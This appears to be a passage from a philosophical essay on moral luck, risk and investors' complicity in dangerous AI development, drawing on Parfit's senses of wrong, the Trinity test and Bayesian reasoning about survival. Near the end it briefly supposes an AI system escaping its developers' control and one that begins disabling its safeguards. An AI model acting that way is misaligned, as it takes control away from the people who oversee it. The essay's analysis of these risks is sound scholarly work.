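They agree that Linda should feel guilty, however, and so should Lucky, though he is less likely to. The negligent driver in *Moral Luck*, who hasn't had his brakes checked, blames himself for a child's death if he can't stop in time, but would have blamed himself only slightly if no child had appeared. That is a fair description of how people feel, and forgetting a brake check may be only a slight fault. But accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe for a good return is a serious fault, even if everybody survives.

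He may also be relieved, and there is nothing wrong with that. He should be glad mainly for the people who could have died, but he can also be glad for himself, because he has no deaths on his conscience and, on Zimmerman's view, has less to answer for. But he shouldn't feel that he has been proved innocent. A drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone and feels only relief will probably drive drunk again.

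Adams mentions "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose" as a standard example of an unfair way to distribute risk. Lucky's arrangement was a little fairer, since he might have died too, but he would keep most of the winnings and the public would suffer most of the losses. Adams is writing about people who aren't at fault, and it would be strange to expect less of someone who is. If Lucky is still living on the profits, people may doubt that he regrets what he did very much.

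Lucky may even expect thanks if the system turns out to cure a lot of diseases. Lamond has a similar case, in which Diane gives a charity a painting worth $5,000, knowing that it may turn out to be by a better artist and fetch $50,000. It does, and Lamond thinks she deserves more praise than if it hadn't. But if she was only hoping for a bigger tax deduction and didn't care about the charity, she deserves no praise, whatever the painting sells for. Lucky wanted his billion to grow, so the patients likewise owe him little or no gratitude.

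## What if there was never any danger?

Suppose that, years after Lucky's company built its system, researchers work out how it behaved and find that it could never have hurt anyone. Lucky thought he was funding a 10% chance of catastrophe, but there was never any danger. He might hope that this is a better defence than having been lucky.

In the original revolver story, Shooter loads a live round, and Target is unharmed because the cylinder stops on an empty chamber. In another version, the round is a dummy from a film set, though Shooter has no reason to suspect that it is. She could not have hurt Target however many times she pulled the trigger. Did she still endanger Target?

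### Fact, belief and evidence

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong", as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* explains. Three of them matter here:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
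- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent believed what the available evidence supports, and those beliefs were true.

We can divide risk in the same way. It may be the actual chance of harm, the chance the agent believes there is, or the chance the evidence supports.

The first of these is harder to pin down than it sounds. Given all the facts, including where the cylinder would stop, the chance of killing Target was zero in both versions. Oberdiek has said that from such an omniscient perspective, risk just disappears. Bowen replies that it disappears only for someone who knows the outcome. Someone who knew everything about the revolver before the spin, but not where the cylinder would stop, would put the chance at one in six with a live round and at zero with a dummy. (In a deterministic world, as Bowen admits, she might be able to work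 out the rest.)

This is close to how professional risk analysts think. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, they treat probability as an objective frequency or propensity, not merely as a degree of belief. If thousands of people played Shooter's game with live rounds, about a sixth of the games would end in a death, whereas none would if they all used dummy rounds.

The table gives the chance of killing Target on each reading. In the last two rows, Shooter has strange beliefs.

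| Version | All the facts | Frequency | Shooter's belief | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live round, empty chamber | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Dummy that looks live | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Live round, empty chamber, but Shooter trusts a lucky charm to stop bullets | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| No round, but Shooter thinks a ghost may load one | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

### Why Oberdiek goes by the evidence

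The lucky charm is a problem for the belief reading, because Shooter's faith in it doesn't make her game acceptable. In his Jotwell review, Simons reports that Oberdiek rejects purely subjective accounts for a similar reason. They can't explain why we fault people who think they are being safe but have ignored evidence that they aren't.

Oberdiek thinks purely objective accounts have the opposite fault: people can't use them. It is hard, for example, to decide how to classify a victim like Mary, with the knife at her throat. Rowe adds that people usually can't find out how much objective risk they are imposing. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two pills is a perfect cure and the other is deadly, but can't tell which is which. She also has a third pill that cures most of the illness. Someone who knew all the facts would choose the perfect cure, but the doctor should choose the third pill.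 If she picked one of the first two and happened to be right, she would still have treated her patient appallingly.

Oberdiek therefore asks what a reasonable person would believe after investigating with reasonable care. He also thinks people should describe a risk in a way they could justify to those who bear it, which means using the gravest description. A mine owner in West Virginia should consider the risk to coal miners, not the lower risk to everybody who lives in coal country. Simons asks whether the owner must also consider the still higher risk to inattentive miners. But the basic idea is sensible, and it counts against an investor who reassures himself that new technologies hardly ever kill everyone. People worry about superintelligence because of how it would differ from earlier technologies.

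Placani, by contrast, combines objective and subjective elements, and assumes that people commit the wrong of risking harm only if they actually make harm more likely. On her view, Shooter's game with the dummy would not be a wrongful risk, though it might be wrong in some other way.

One argument for Placani's view is that a bystander who knew about the dummy shouldn't break Shooter's wrist to protect Target. But the bystander's evidence differs from Shooter's, and on his evidence Target doesn't need protecting. He could still tell Shooter that what she did was outrageous. Rowe likewise thinks that Beth wrongs Adam even though her revolver holds only a blank.

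Parfit thought we should use all of these senses of "wrong", because people who use only some of them may disagree needlessly. The evidence-relative sense seems the most useful for judging whether someone wronged people by endangering them. It gives the right answer about the charm and the ghost, and people can apply it before they act.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory set off the first nuclear explosion, a test called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert. Some of them had worried that a nuclear explosion might burn up the atmosphere.

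At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The heat from this fusion would make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret, and they also discussed whether the hydrogen in the oceans might ignite. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men thought further experiments were needed to confirm that this couldn't happen.

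Historians differ slightly on what the physicists knew by 1945. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, writes that Hans Bethe, who headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, showed that the atmosphere could not ignite, and that Emil Konopinski later showed this too. Wiescher and Langanke agree that Bethe thought ignition very unlikely, but point out that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so in their view the physicists could not yet call it impossible.

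Either way, the project went ahead. General Leslie Groves, its military commander, insisted on holding the test on the 16th because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam. In the last hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed, though he later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The flash was so bright and lasted so long that James Conant, one of the senior officials watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

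Häggström tells this story as a precedent for AI companies. In his version, three physicists found the danger very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", and the project went ahead with the test while the question was still open. The quotation is accurate, but the order of events is wrong. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote that report in 1946, the year after the test, so the project couldn't have ignored its call for further work. There were earlier calculations, but it isn't clear how closely they resembled the later ones. Häggström's main point still holds, because physicists who still wanted experiments in 1946 can't have had them before the test.

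The 1946 report compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Because air is transparent to X-rays, much of the energy would escape. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But the margin was smaller at higher temperatures, and the report was less reassuring about much bigger bombs. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily the nuclei in air fuse. Nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know. The nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed, and we now know that Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere.

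So the physicists had been playing with a dummy round. On the factual reading, the risk to the world was zero in 1942, in 1945 and ever since. But Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. The nitrogen had not changed in the meantime, so Teller must have been thinking of the evidence. (He wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the contrast.)

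It is hard to say how large the evidence-relative risk was. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

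expected deaths. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. If we went by belief, the same test would have been riskier for Compton to approve than for Bethe.

### Can complicity turn out never to have existed?

If only factual risks wrong people, Lender can't tell whether there was any wrong to be complicit in. If the round was a dummy, Shooter didn't endanger Target, so Lender didn't help endanger anyone. Lender might feel guilty for decades before somebody discovered that the round was a dummy. In the same way, a financier might publicly apologise for endangering the world and then withdraw the apology when researchers found that there had never been any danger.

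The strictest factual reading is even odder because it counts all the facts, including the outcome, which makes the risk zero whenever nobody is hurt. For financiers, this amounts to suspended complicity, and anyone who thinks Lender is complicit in the original game has to reject this reading.

If evidence-relative risks wrong people, Shooter wronged Target with the dummy too, and Lender was complicit. Lucky was also complicit, even if his company's system was harmless, as long as the evidence at the time really pointed to a serious danger. It isn't enough that he and the company's staff were frightened. Suppose they had misread a few alarming experiments, and any careful outsider could have explained the mistake. Lucky might still be to blame for funding what he took to be a grave danger, but the company would not have wronged the public by endangering it. Critics who think the talk of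 extinction is baseless can therefore accept the evidence-relative reading and still deny that investors are complicit.

Lender and Shooter may also have different evidence. Suppose Lender knows that the round is a dummy and sells it to Shooter to stop her from buying a live one elsewhere. On Shooter's evidence the game is as dangerous as ever, so she still wrongs Target. Lender has helped her, but has protected Target by doing so. A financier with excellent private evidence that a feared system was harmless could defend himself in the same way, although he ought to share that evidence with everyone else.

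Some explanations of why imposing a risk on people wrongs them don't fit neatly into this scheme. If Bowen is right that Target has a complaint only when she could easily have been harmed, it matters where the dummy round came from. Had Shooter taken it from a box of mostly live rounds, Target could easily have died. But nitrogen could not easily have behaved differently, so on his view the Trinity physicists wronged nobody by risking igniting the atmosphere, however worrying their evidence was.

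I don't think the physicists are excused just because the bomb test could never have ignited the atmosphere. If their calculations had shown a 10% chance that it would, going ahead would have been monstrous, even though the nitrogen would have been just as harmless. Their real defence is that they had investigated the danger and had good theoretical reasons to think it remote. Today's AI companies can't say the same about superintelligence if Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet for aligning it.

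### How little survival proves

Fifty years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that there was never much danger, though Lucky may think they show it.

Suppose that before a company builds its system, someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Imagine 1,000 such ventures.

1. In 500 of them the risk is 20%. About 100 end in catastrophe and 400 don't.
2. In the other 500 the risk is 1%. About 5 end in catastrophe and 495 don't.
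3. That leaves 895 ventures without a catastrophe, and in 400 of these the risk was 20%.

After no catastrophe, the probability that the risk was 20% is therefore

400 / 895 ≈ 45%.

When no harm occurs, the probability that the risk was 20% falls by only about five percentage points, because a risk of that size usually causes no harm. The average estimate of the danger falls only from 10.5% to about 9.5%.

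The result is much the same if the alternative is no danger at all. All 500 safe ventures then avoid catastrophe, and the probability that the risk was 20% falls to 400 / 900, or about 44%. Lucky can be slightly more confident that he was playing with a dummy, but he would be silly to regard the matter as settled.

Even this may be too generous. Some people argue that survivors learn less from their survival if the catastrophe would have killed everyone, because nobody could have observed it. If they learn nothing, the probability stays at 50%. The question is disputed, but it does not help Lucky.

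A long record of survival would be better evidence. If each venture carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 14 independent ventures would be about 4%. But AI companies keep building more capable systems, so surviving a weak one is little evidence about the risk from a strong one.

Kent discusses a case with a much longer record. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon, and physicists used facts like this to calculate upper limits on the danger. One group put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million and said that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were at that limit,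 running the collider for that long would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The true risk may be far below the limit, but we can't use survival alone to estimate how far below.

An explanation of why a system was safe could tell us more. Suppose researchers examine the system and find that it had no way to escape its developers' control. Suppose too that they would be 20 times as likely to find this if the risk had been 1% as if it had been 20%. The 400 high-risk ventures then count for only a twentieth as much, and the probability that the risk was 20% falls to

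20 / (20 + 495) ≈ 4%.

So one good explanation would be slightly stronger evidence of safety than 14 lucky escapes. Similarly, the best reason to think there was no danger of Trinity igniting the atmosphere is our understanding of how hot air loses energy, not the fact that it didn't ignite.

Evidence can also go the other way. Suppose the company's records show that the system had begun to disable its safeguards and stopped only because of a power cut, and that such a near miss is five times as likely if the risk was 20%. The probability of the higher risk is then

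2,000 / (2,000 + 495) ≈ 80%.

Lucky would have survived, and would have much more reason than before to think that he had put everyone in danger.
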